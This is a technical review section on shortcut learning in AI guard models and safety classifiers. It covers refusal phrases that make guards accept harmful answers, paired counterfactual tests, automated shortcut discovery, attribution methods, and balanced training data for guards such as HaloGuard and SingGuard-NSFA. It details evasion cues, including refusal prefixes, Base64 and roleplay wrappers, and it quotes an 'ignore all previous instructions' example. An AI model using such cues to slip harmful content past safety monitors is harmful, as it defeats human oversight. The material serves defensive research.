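### Refusal phrases

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models can mistake a chatbot's harmful answer for a safe one if it contains a phrase like "I cannot fulfill your request." The likely cause is that developers building training data tend to get safe answers to harmful requests from models that refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training.

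The researchers counted the labels in two datasets. WildGuardMix has 10,651 refusals among its answers to harmful prompts, and none of them is labelled "harmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled "harmful". These low counts are partly due to how refusals are defined. Under the labelling rules in *WildGuard* (2024), an answer that first refuses and then complies does not count as a refusal, so the audit may have missed some harmful answers that contain refusal phrases. The phrases are also unusually easy to learn because they vary so little. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse, found that 72% of 144 short refusals from GPT-4o were identical.

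Feng and colleagues inserted refusal sentences into 282 harmful answers without changing anything else. The table shows the share of these answers that a guard correctly flagged at first but accepted when at least one of three refusal sentences was placed at the start. For comparison, they also tested three other sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The last column shows the effect of a remedy described below.

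| Guard model | Refusal sentence | Other sentence | Refusal sentence, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | not tested |
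| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | not tested |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which were trained on the two audited datasets, were the most affected on average. The two Nemotron guards hardly reacted to refusals in particular. They were trained on Aegis2, which includes 5,200 extra safe answers that refuse and also explain the danger or suggest an alternative. This fits the explanation based on training data, although the guards also differ in other ways.

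The evidence is strong for the smaller LlamaGuard3 and weaker for the larger Qwen3Guard, where refusal sentences reduced performance by only about two points more than unrelated ones. The position of the refusal also mattered. The smaller LlamaGuard3 wrongly accepted 39.1% of the harmful answers in a second benchmark when the refusal came at the end, but the team tested unrelated sentences only at the start.

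WildGuard's verdicts depended on the whole refusal rather than any single word. The phrase "fulfill your request" changed none of them, "I cannot" changed 4.6%, the full sentence changed 21.4%, and the version with an apology changed 37.7%. An association score for single words would have understated the effect of this cue.

The guards didn't always misclassify the altered answer as a refusal. Five of them separately classify whether an answer refuses the request. When a refusal sentence made one of these guards accept a harmful answer, this second classification also changed to "refusal" in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard.

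#### Masking the components behind the shortcut

The remedy, called sparse complementary masking, switches off the parts of a guard that produce the mistake, without retraining the rest. For most guards it works as follows:

1. The researchers collect up to 300 examples in which a refusal sentence changes a correct verdict, and 150 ordinary examples of refusals and compliant answers.
2. They attach an on-off switch to every neuron and every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens).
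3. A training procedure divides these components into two groups. One group alone must reproduce the guard's original verdicts on the ordinary examples, and the other alone must reproduce its mistaken verdicts after a refusal sentence.
4. A penalty keeps the group responsible for the mistakes small, and the researchers then switch it off permanently.

This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers missed because of a refusal sentence fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The training examples had the refusal only at the start, but the method also helped when the refusal came in the middle or at the end, and on two other benchmarks. The guards that give a verdict on refusal could still recognise real refusals, though their average recall fell from 98.9% to 96.9%.

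Masking a known phrase worked much better than Fomin's attempts to remove information about a prompt's origin. A refusal phrase is a single cue that researchers can insert at will, which gives the procedure clean examples of the mistake. Dataset origin involves many overlapping cues, some of which also help identify attacks.

Some of the improvement may come from guards becoming more likely to flag any answer, harmful or not. The smaller LlamaGuard3 caught 77% of the original harmful answers after masking, up from 64%, but its F1 fell slightly. Those figures imply its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%.

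## Testing by intervention whether a classifier uses a feature

The experiment with refusal phrases gave unusually direct evidence because the researchers changed only the inserted sentence. Most claims that a classifier relies on a feature start from a correlation between the feature and either the training labels or the classifier's own predictions, but neither correlation shows that the classifier uses the feature.

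Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in every language. If 30% of the Portuguese requests in a test set are harmful but only 5% of the English ones are, the guard will flag 30.5% of the Portuguese requests and 9.3% of the English ones. Its flags will correlate with Portuguese even though language has no effect on its verdicts.

Comparing only the harmless requests would remove this confusion, but the harmless Portuguese requests might still be longer or concern riskier subjects. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which negative texts contain more typos than positive ones, so comparing a model's average scores for the two groups measures the effect of typos as well as sentiment.

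Nobody can list every such difference, but a researcher can avoid them by changing the feature within a text and leaving the rest alone. In the earlier notation for counterfactual invariance, the aim is to average

f(X(Portuguese)) − f(X(English))

over the same requests, instead of comparing the averages of two separate collections.

### A paired test, step by step

1. Choose one feature and define exactly what counts as having it. Choose the texts before running the classifier on any edited version, so that the results can't influence the choice.
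2. Turn each text into a counterfactual pair by changing the feature. Use both harmful and harmless texts.
3. Check that the feature changed and the meaning didn't. A program can often do the first check. The second needs people, or a model that doesn't know the intended label.
4. Add a placebo edit that should make no difference, such as the whitespace change that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used in LinguaGuardBench.
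5. Run the classifier on every version, and record changes in verdicts and log-odds separately for harmful and harmless texts.
6. Test some pairs that differ in meaning but hardly at all in surface, since invariance alone isn't enough.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) follows the first two steps closely. For each of four kinds of task, the researchers chose eight safe and eight unsafe agent actions containing a certain surface marker. They fixed all 64 actions and their edits before running any guard on the edited versions, but they had already seen guards' verdicts on the originals. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 because its verdicts on safe actions had the strongest association with the marker among seven configurations, so its results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

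To see how to read the results, suppose a team translates 200 harmful and 200 harmless English requests into Spanish, and all of them pass the check on meaning. These invented counts show the verdicts of a guard model:

| | Flagged in both languages | Flagged only in English | Flagged only in Spanish | Flagged in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 6 | 24 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 4 | 32 | 156 |

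Translation changes the verdict on 15% of the harmful requests and 18% of the harmless ones. If the placebo edit changes the verdict on 3% and 2%, the adjusted flip rates are 12 and 16 percentage points.

In Spanish, the guard flags more harmful requests (174, up from 156) and more harmless ones (40, up from 12), which points to a language cue rather than weak comprehension. Of the 36 harmless requests whose verdict changed, 32 were flagged only in Spanish and 4 only in the original. If language made no difference, the split should be about even, and one at least this uneven towards Spanish would happen by chance about once in a million tests.

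Counting only label flips can miss an effect. If a harmless request's score rises from 0.02 to 0.30, it stays below a threshold of 0.5, but its log-odds have risen by 3.0 nats. A lower threshold, or a second cue in the same text, could then make the request a false positive.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a text's position in the conversation and its length were enough for an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation for injection probes. They also tested probes on pairs that differ in meaning, comparing each attack with the same conversation without the injection. Standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of the clean conversations, and 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection.

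### Edits that change more than the feature

Language models can produce pairs of texts cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But a model instructed to change one property often changes others too.

To measure the problem, the team added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model. The first letter should have no effect on the score. One typo-filled review that began with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

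Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original feature:

effect = f(text rewritten twice) − f(text rewritten once)

The second rewrite began with "It" again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. The correction also worked on a sentiment classifier, where the researchers measured the effect of a review's length. As they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the test data, the simple comparison of averages showed a growing effect. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite drifted slightly.

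The method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions and don't interact with the feature. Translation could violate the first assumption. If a model makes requests more formal when translating them into Spanish and more casual when translating them into English, the two rewrites will differ in tone as well as language.

The test can also miss a classifier's bias if the judge that checks whether paired texts have the same meaning shares that bias. Suppose a toxicity classifier and the language model used as the judge both score African American English as ruder than it is. The judge may reject faithful pairs because it scores one version as ruder, and those pairs would have exposed the classifier's bias. A judge from another model family helps only if it doesn't have the same bias. Readers who know the dialect well are a better check, at least on a sample.

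### Finding and testing shortcuts automatically

A paired test needs a feature to test, and the developer may not know which one to suspect. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates the search as well as the test:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, looks for errors in the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. The pipeline then merges near-duplicates.
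3. A statistical test looks for associations between patterns and labels in 70% of the sample, then checks whether they recur in the other 30%.
4. A screening step takes examples where a pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than when the pattern is absent.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the intended label. GPT-4o gets feedback on failed edits and tries again.
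6. The pipeline confirms a pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

The third step has to allow for the large number of tests. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples, and 172 remained after the second step. Testing each one against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 would pass a 5% cut-off by chance even if no pattern were associated with any label.

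The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted results on average. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts the first k results. After the repeat test and further filtering, the researchers kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

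#### Results on language inference

All ten patterns passed the screening step for both BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. The edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs of each model. The table lists six of the ten.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
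| Premise and hypothesis have more than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| One text has a word like "all" or "always", the other a word like "none" or "never" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
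| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The test confirmed every pattern for at least one model except the one with the strongest correlation. The researchers take this as evidence that correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. But the test of that pattern used only 27 pairs, and the researchers estimated a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. BERT's average shift of −7.4 points was larger than for some confirmed patterns, so BERT may well use this one too. The fourth row is better evidence, because RoBERTa showed almost no shift across 78 pairs in the run with detailed figures, despite an odds ratio above 5.

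The edits can also fail to remove the feature. In one example, the premise mentions temples in Nepal built as pagodas, and the hypothesis denies that any exist "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". The code counted the negation as removed because "cannot" wasn't on its list of negation words. A classifier that responds to negation in general could still use the new wording, so the test may understate how much it relies on negation.

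Other weaknesses could exaggerate a classifier's reliance on a feature. When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. Some edits also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from the language-inference and toxicity tests and found that 94 preserved the label. Qwen3-32B matched the majority's label on 80.3% of a harder set of examples, chosen because people often disagree about them.

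#### Results on sentiment and toxicity

On film reviews, the patterns were lists of words such as "superb" and "awful". Only 13 of the 20 patterns from two datasets had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them for BERT. The average shift was 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other. This helps check the method by showing that GPT-4o's rewriting doesn't always move a classifier's scores.

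The researchers expected this result because sentiment words express what the label measures. However, the test can't show that BERT understands the reviews. If an edit removes "awful" but keeps the review negative, the edited review must contain other negative wording, so a classifier that only counted positive and negative words would give it much the same score as before.

For toxicity, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Removing religious words lowered BERT's toxicity score by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. A stricter test that removed one pattern at a time still confirmed nine of the ten for BERT. The large shift for insults shows that BERT uses them, but not that they are a shortcut, since an insult can be part of what makes a comment toxic.

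#### Retraining with the confirmed patterns

The researchers used the same code to retrain the classifiers, since it can group training examples by pattern and label. They tested language inference on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is often misleading. The most successful method trained BERT alongside a small model that was given only the patterns, which made them less useful for BERT to learn. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on ordinary test data.

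BERT's accuracy on examples where overlap misleads rose from about 5% to 37%, averaged over the three kinds of sentence pair in which the hypothesis doesn't follow, but it still failed most of them.

On the CivilComments toxicity data, retraining only the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% in the worst group with hand-labelled groups, so automatic patterns can apparently replace that labelling. But with the method that had worked best on HANS in its basic form, simple word statistics gave a higher worst-group accuracy (69.3%) than the patterns from *UNMASK* (66.0%).

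The causal test contributed little to these gains. Retraining on the nine patterns that passed the stricter test gave 71.8%, compared with 70.7% for all ten, a difference well within the variation between runs. Retraining on the unconfirmed sentiment patterns also left accuracy on film reviews almost unchanged. The test is more useful for finding out what a classifier does than for improving its training data.

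The search can find only cues that a short line of code can express, which excludes most differences in topic, style or dialect. It also missed two of the eight demographic groups labelled in CivilComments, "male" and "female". When the researchers searched a set of instruction-following answers, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test. They couldn't tell whether the data had no surface cues or had cues that their code couldn't express.

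### Looking for cues in a model's features

A sparse autoencoder can suggest cues that are hard to write as a rule. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers that the team trained on autoencoder features to detect prompts about biological weapons. One feature had a large weight towards "harmless", so the team looked at the texts that activated it and found instructions about academic formatting, such as the length of a paper and the style of its headings.

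In three of the artificial datasets, the feature was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts, mostly harmless ones. Removing the feature and retraining made the classifier worse on most of the artificial datasets but made no difference on the human-written one, as one would expect if the feature were a shortcut introduced by the artificial data.

The researchers then tested the cue directly by adding formatting text to harmful prompts. Most verdicts shifted to "harmless", both for the feature-based classifier and for an ordinary probe on the model's raw activations. Other added text, which they had chosen by inspecting the ordinary probe's weights, had much less effect. As a rough control, this comparison rules out the possibility that any extra text would have changed the verdicts.

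Features also seemed to help with unfamiliar surface forms. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in Base64, the feature-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary probe. Bricken and colleagues called their results preliminary. Later evidence is less encouraging, as Fomin's sparse-autoencoder probes lost about eight points on datasets left out of training.

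Researchers can also intervene on the features themselves. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a standard test in which a classifier learns to predict people's professions from data where profession correlates with gender. Researchers then set the features that represent gender to zero and measure accuracy on balanced data. Accuracy improves most when the autoencoder has separated gender from profession, because if the two overlap, removing gender also damages the information about profession.

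### Testing word-attribution methods with planted shortcuts

Developers often use attribution methods to look for shortcuts in a classifier. These methods score each word by its apparent contribution to a prediction, but different methods can give the same word very different scores. For one film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, another gave it the lowest, and two more gave it a middling score.

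Filippova and Ebert, with colleagues at Google, tested such methods on classifiers that had learned the shortcut described earlier, the order of two planted nonsense words. The researchers therefore knew that these two words should get the highest scores. They compared four methods:

- Gradient length measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word.
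- Gradient times input multiplies that response by the numbers themselves.
- Integrated Gradients averages the response over many steps from a blank text to the real one.
- LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

The table gives the share of the two top-scoring words that were planted. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

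| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients (best setting) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Gradient length scored perfectly on BERT but found only about one of the two words on the LSTM, while gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Small changes to a method also affected its score. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut the score on BERT from 1.00 to 0.42. With Integrated Gradients, the score on BERT ranged from 0.10 to 0.71 depending on the blank text and output scale.

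A method that found a simple shortcut did not always find a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input always found a single planted word in long film reviews, but its score fell to 0.35 when the shortcut worked only if a second word was present. Before using one of these methods, a developer should therefore plant a similar shortcut in the same kind of model and check that the method finds it.

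Even a reliable method can only highlight words. If a classifier relies on a text's language, nearly every word carries the cue, and highlighting them may not show what they have in common. Filippova, Ebert and their colleagues tested only shortcuts made of particular words, and they note that highlights don't show how a model combines its inputs.

Attention weights, which control how much information a model takes from each token, can also be misleading. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) tested a classifier that received the first five words of each text plus four meaningless tokens, "A" to "D", while its attention component saw the whole text. One version put up to 68% of its attention on "A" for positive texts and 93% on the other three for negative ones. The attention component had apparently learned to signal the label by choosing which meaningless token to weight. Someone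 who read the weights as an explanation would have concluded that these tokens determined the sentiment.

### Tracing a shortcut to attention heads

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for the parts of a model that carry out a shortcut. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. Inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

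The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. They ran the model on a review with the shortcut name, then on the same review with a random name that had the same number of tokens. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If this changed the verdict's score, the component had carried some of the name's influence.

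A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect, copying information about the name to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. As a check, the researchers inserted these heads' activations for the "negative" actor into runs with a random name. This reproduced a little over half of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews, so other parts of the model also contribute.

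Their attribution method, head-based token attribution, uses the same heads to score each token i:

score(i) = Σ A(h, i) × D(h, i)

The sum runs over the heads h with the largest effect on the label. A is the attention a head gives to the token, and D measures how strongly the information the head would copy from that token favours one label over the other. By AUC, the method separated shortcut names from random ones about as well as LIME, but it left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes a threshold easier to set. It needs one run of the model per text, whereas LIME needed 3,000.

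The researchers then switched off the heads. The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on unaltered reviews changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining loss came from the "positive" actor, whose name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points.

This is stronger evidence than a word score because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and measured the result. But they tested only one small model and one kind of cue, and changing a model's activations isn't always equivalent to changing its input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the question of when the two are equivalent as open.

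When a researcher switches off some attention heads, later heads can also compensate for them. Eshuijs and colleagues found that more components contributed to the shortcut when the names were rarer in training, which would make a rare cue harder to remove this way.

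## Training data that separates meaning from surface form

Switching off the components behind a shortcut repairs a classifier that has already learned it. Developers who control the training data can instead try to prevent the shortcut by making every surface form appear with both labels.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 harmful texts and 10,000 benign ones, and that 3,000 of the harmful texts but only 30 of the benign ones are in Base64. The probability that an encoded text is harmful is then 3,000 / 3,030, or 99%, so encoding alone provides 4.6 nats of evidence that a text is harmful. If the developers encode another 2,970 of the benign texts, the probability falls to 3,000 / 6,000, or 50%, and the evidence falls to zero.

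The target is 50% only because the two labels are equally common here. If there were 20,000 benign texts, 3,000 of them encoded, half of the encoded texts would still be harmful, but only 29% of the plain ones would be (7,000 of 24,000), so encoding would still be a sign of harm. The developers would need 6,000 encoded benign texts, so that 30% of each class is encoded.

The added texts also have to resemble the harmful ones in other respects, such as length. If all the encoded benign texts were two-word greetings, a classifier could learn that long encoded texts are harmful. Exact balance may matter less, since the LessWrong study found that a fixed number of counterexamples could be enough even in a large dataset.

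### Balancing combinations

Balancing language and encoding separately can leave their combination predictive. In this invented dataset, each label has 6,000 texts:

| | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, encoded | 2,700 | 300 | 90% |
| English, plain | 300 | 2,700 | 10% |
| Spanish, encoded | 300 | 2,700 | 10% |
| Spanish, plain | 2,700 | 300 | 90% |

Half of the English texts are harmful, as are half of the Spanish, half of the encoded and half of the plain texts, so checking language or encoding alone would reveal no problem. But a classifier that flags encoded English and plain Spanish would be right 90% of the time without using the meaning of any text. A team could end up with such data by encoding its English attacks, translating the rest into Spanish, and then filling the gaps with whatever benign texts it had.

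If each harmful text is paired with a benign one, and both get the same language and encoding, every combination of language and encoding contains equal numbers of harmful and benign texts. Choosing the language and encoding at random, independently of the label, gives roughly the same balance in a large dataset. With either method, a quality filter can upset this balance if it removes more texts with one label than the other.

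### From edited reviews to guard models

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, popularized building training data from pairs of texts. They had people edit texts, including film reviews, just enough to change the correct label. An actor's name in a positive review would usually remain after the edit, so it would appear in a negative review too. Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

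In the same year, Gardner and co-authors applied the idea to testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They proposed that dataset creators make small changes to their test examples, usually in ways that change the correct label. Models did significantly worse on these "contrast sets" than on the original tests.

Both methods change the meaning of a text while keeping most of its surface form. For a guard model, developers also need to vary the surface form of both harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. Several recent guard models combine both approaches.

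### HaloGuard 1.0

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes the most systematic attempt to separate meaning from surface form in training data. HaloGuard is a pair of openly available guard models that classify users' prompts, one with 0.8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for ordinary harmless content, and divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Language models then generated prompts for each subcategory.

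#### Benign twins

For every harmful subcategory, the developers defined a benign twin that keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, the subcategory on choosing an accelerant for arson shares terms such as "pour pattern" and "ignition point" with questions about fire investigation. Each benign twin takes one of nine angles, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic. A single call to a language model produces both the harmful prompt and its twin, so that they share style as well as vocabulary.

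The finished corpus contains 1,259,451 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Harmless prompts close to a harmful topic train the classifier not to flag a question about malware defence, and ordinary harmless prompts train it not to flag a recipe because of its odd formatting. Every subcategory has twins, though some individual prompts have none. In the pool of generated prompts that the developers drew on for the corpus, 231,231 records belong to a pair.

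Twins also complicate testing, because a classifier trained on a harmful prompt can do well or badly on its twin in the test set by having memorized the topic. The developers therefore kept each prompt, its twin, and all their translations and altered versions in the same split.

#### Wrappers and encodings

The developers then varied the form of the prompts. Language models reframed some of them using more than 60 patterns common in attacks, such as roleplay, claims of authority and research pretexts. A program altered others, for example by encoding them in Base64, substituting look-alike letters, adding unusual spacing or putting the text in a code block. The rule was to apply the same changes to both sides of a pair, so that neither a roleplay frame nor a Base64 string would indicate the label.

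In the source pool, 210,396 records have a mechanical alteration, 74,419 have an attack pattern, and 25,558 have both. These totals are not broken down by label, and the released corpus has no tags for the alterations, so an outsider can't easily check whether Base64, for example, is as common among the harmless prompts as among the harmful ones.

#### Forty-six languages

The training data for an early version of HaloGuard included translations of only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It gave near-certain unsafe scores to harmless sentences such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

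They responded by translating harmful prompts and their benign twins into 46 languages. They left out the prompts with attack patterns, whose framings were specific to English, but applied mechanical alterations to the translations. Twenty of these alterations work in any script, and 11 work only in Latin script.

The balance was hard to maintain because translation models refused some harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% per language. Unlimited translation also initially added so many harmless prompts that the classifier began to miss harmful ones in English, so the developers capped the number of translations per subcategory and language. In the final corpus, 45.4% of the English prompts are harmful, compared with 25% to 36% in the other language groups. Language and label are therefore still correlated, but in the opposite direction from the early version.

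#### Results in English

The table gives F1 scores on seven benchmarks, next to the best score among the eight other open guard models the developers tested.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
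| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 |
| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 |

The smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger model, the report gives 3.5% and 9.6% in one place and 4.7% and 7.7% in another. The developers reviewed 1,420 of the errors against their own policies and judged the benchmark's label wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting those labels would reduce the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%, but its false positive rate only to 3.2%, because nearly all the wrongly flagged prompts really were safe.

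These are strong results for such small models. However, the developers used prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both Aegis datasets as style references and hard examples. Some of HaloGuard's advantage on the tests from those datasets may come from training on similar prompts.

No ablation (a comparison with a version that lacks one component) measures the effect of each design choice. The developers didn't train a HaloGuard on otherwise identical data without benign twins, without wrappers on the harmless examples, or with unbalanced languages. The closest comparison is the early version that flagged Chinese weather reports, but the HaloGuard report gives no error rates for it. The report also gives no separate error rates for encoded prompts, so we don't know whether the model interprets Base64 better than other guards or is less likely to flag it.

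#### Results in other languages

The multilingual results are mixed. These are the error rates of the smaller model, with the share of harmful prompts in each group's training data:

| Language group | Harmful share in training | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
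| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The developers compare these rates with the 4.3% of safe prompts that the model flagged on the English benchmarks, and conclude that it flags too much in every other group. But on this test it also flagged 22.1% of the English prompts, so it does no worse on Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script than on English. This suggests that the model no longer treats non-Latin script in general as a sign of harm.

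The large failures in the last two rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai. PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in 17 languages, has only one Indic language and one Southeast Asian one, and weighting each group by its number of languages in that test reproduces the report's overall false-positive rates for both models.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes these failures partly to a lack of harmful training examples in the two groups. Its own figures don't fit that explanation, since three other groups have even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false positives. The model also misses more harmful prompts in the two groups, so a simple language cue doesn't explain the failures well either. It seems to be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in these languages, and to flag prompts when it can't tell. Balancing the data doesn't improve a small model's command of Hindi, and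 the 4-billion-parameter model still flagged 60.7% of safe prompts in the Indic group.

### Paired attacks in SingGuard-NSFA

The agent guard *SingGuard-NSFA*, whose harmless Base64 and pinyin examples were described earlier, also uses pairs of risky and harmless examples. Its developers gave 74 open language models the definitions of 185 risks and asked each model to write risky examples together with harmless ones that share their surface features. Because every model wrote both kinds, a model's writing style should not indicate whether an example is risky.

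The published examples include several pairs with unusual surface forms:

| Form | Risky | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Decode and execute a string that means "ignore all previous instructions" | Decode and display "Hello World" |
| Unicode codes | Decode and execute "hacking" | Decode and display "Hello" |
| Swahili | Asks how to hack a network | Asks for help with learning Swahili |
| Mixed languages | Asks for help to crack a password | Asks for help to debug code |

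Matching everything between the risky and harmless versions is difficult. In the first two pairs, both risky versions contain the word "execute" and both harmless ones contain "display", so a classifier could separate them by that word without decoding anything. These pairs are illustrations of the risk categories, so the much larger training set may not have the same flaw.

The developers translated every English example, harmful or harmless, into Chinese and one other language. They chose the other language at random, from 11 widely used languages for half of the examples and from 120 rarer ones for the other half. Random choice should make language nearly independent of the label. A filter then discarded translations that a language model labelled differently from the original, which could disturb this balance if it rejected more texts of one class. The final set for users' requests has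 935,405 examples in 133 languages, and 54% of the examples are harmless.

The 9-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 97.0% on the developers' own multilingual test of requests and 91.3% on a second test built from five public datasets on agent security. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of harmless requests in the first test and 33% in the second. The harmless requests in the second test may be unusually hard to classify, but the gap also suggests that the training pairs don't cover all the ways a harmless request can resemble an attack.

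One ablation compares sources of training data, another adds a new risk category, and a third attaches the same detection method to another guard. None removes the pairing, so the results can't show how much the pairing contributes.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

HaloGuard's design builds on work at Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of harmful and harmless categories, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples for each. They altered the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that come before the conversation, and adding known attack techniques, sometimes several at once.

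It isn't clear whether the harmless examples received the same alterations at the same rates. Sharma and colleagues say the data for their first system included augmented examples of both classes, but they omit some details for security reasons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions variations in style and language but doesn't break them down by label. According to the summary, the company also used a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor. If those queries were all in plain English, they would have made plain English somewhat more typical of harmless text.

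The classifier's instructions are to flag any attempt to teach the AI a cipher or another form of encryption, whatever the hidden message says, and to flag conversations that are too garbled to understand. Using a cipher is therefore part of what the label measures, so it isn't a surface feature in the sense used here. Adding encrypted bread recipes labelled "harmless" to the training data would contradict this policy. The policy disadvantages people with innocent reasons to use codes, but the developers chose it openly instead of letting the classifier learn it from skewed data.

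#### What the experiments tested

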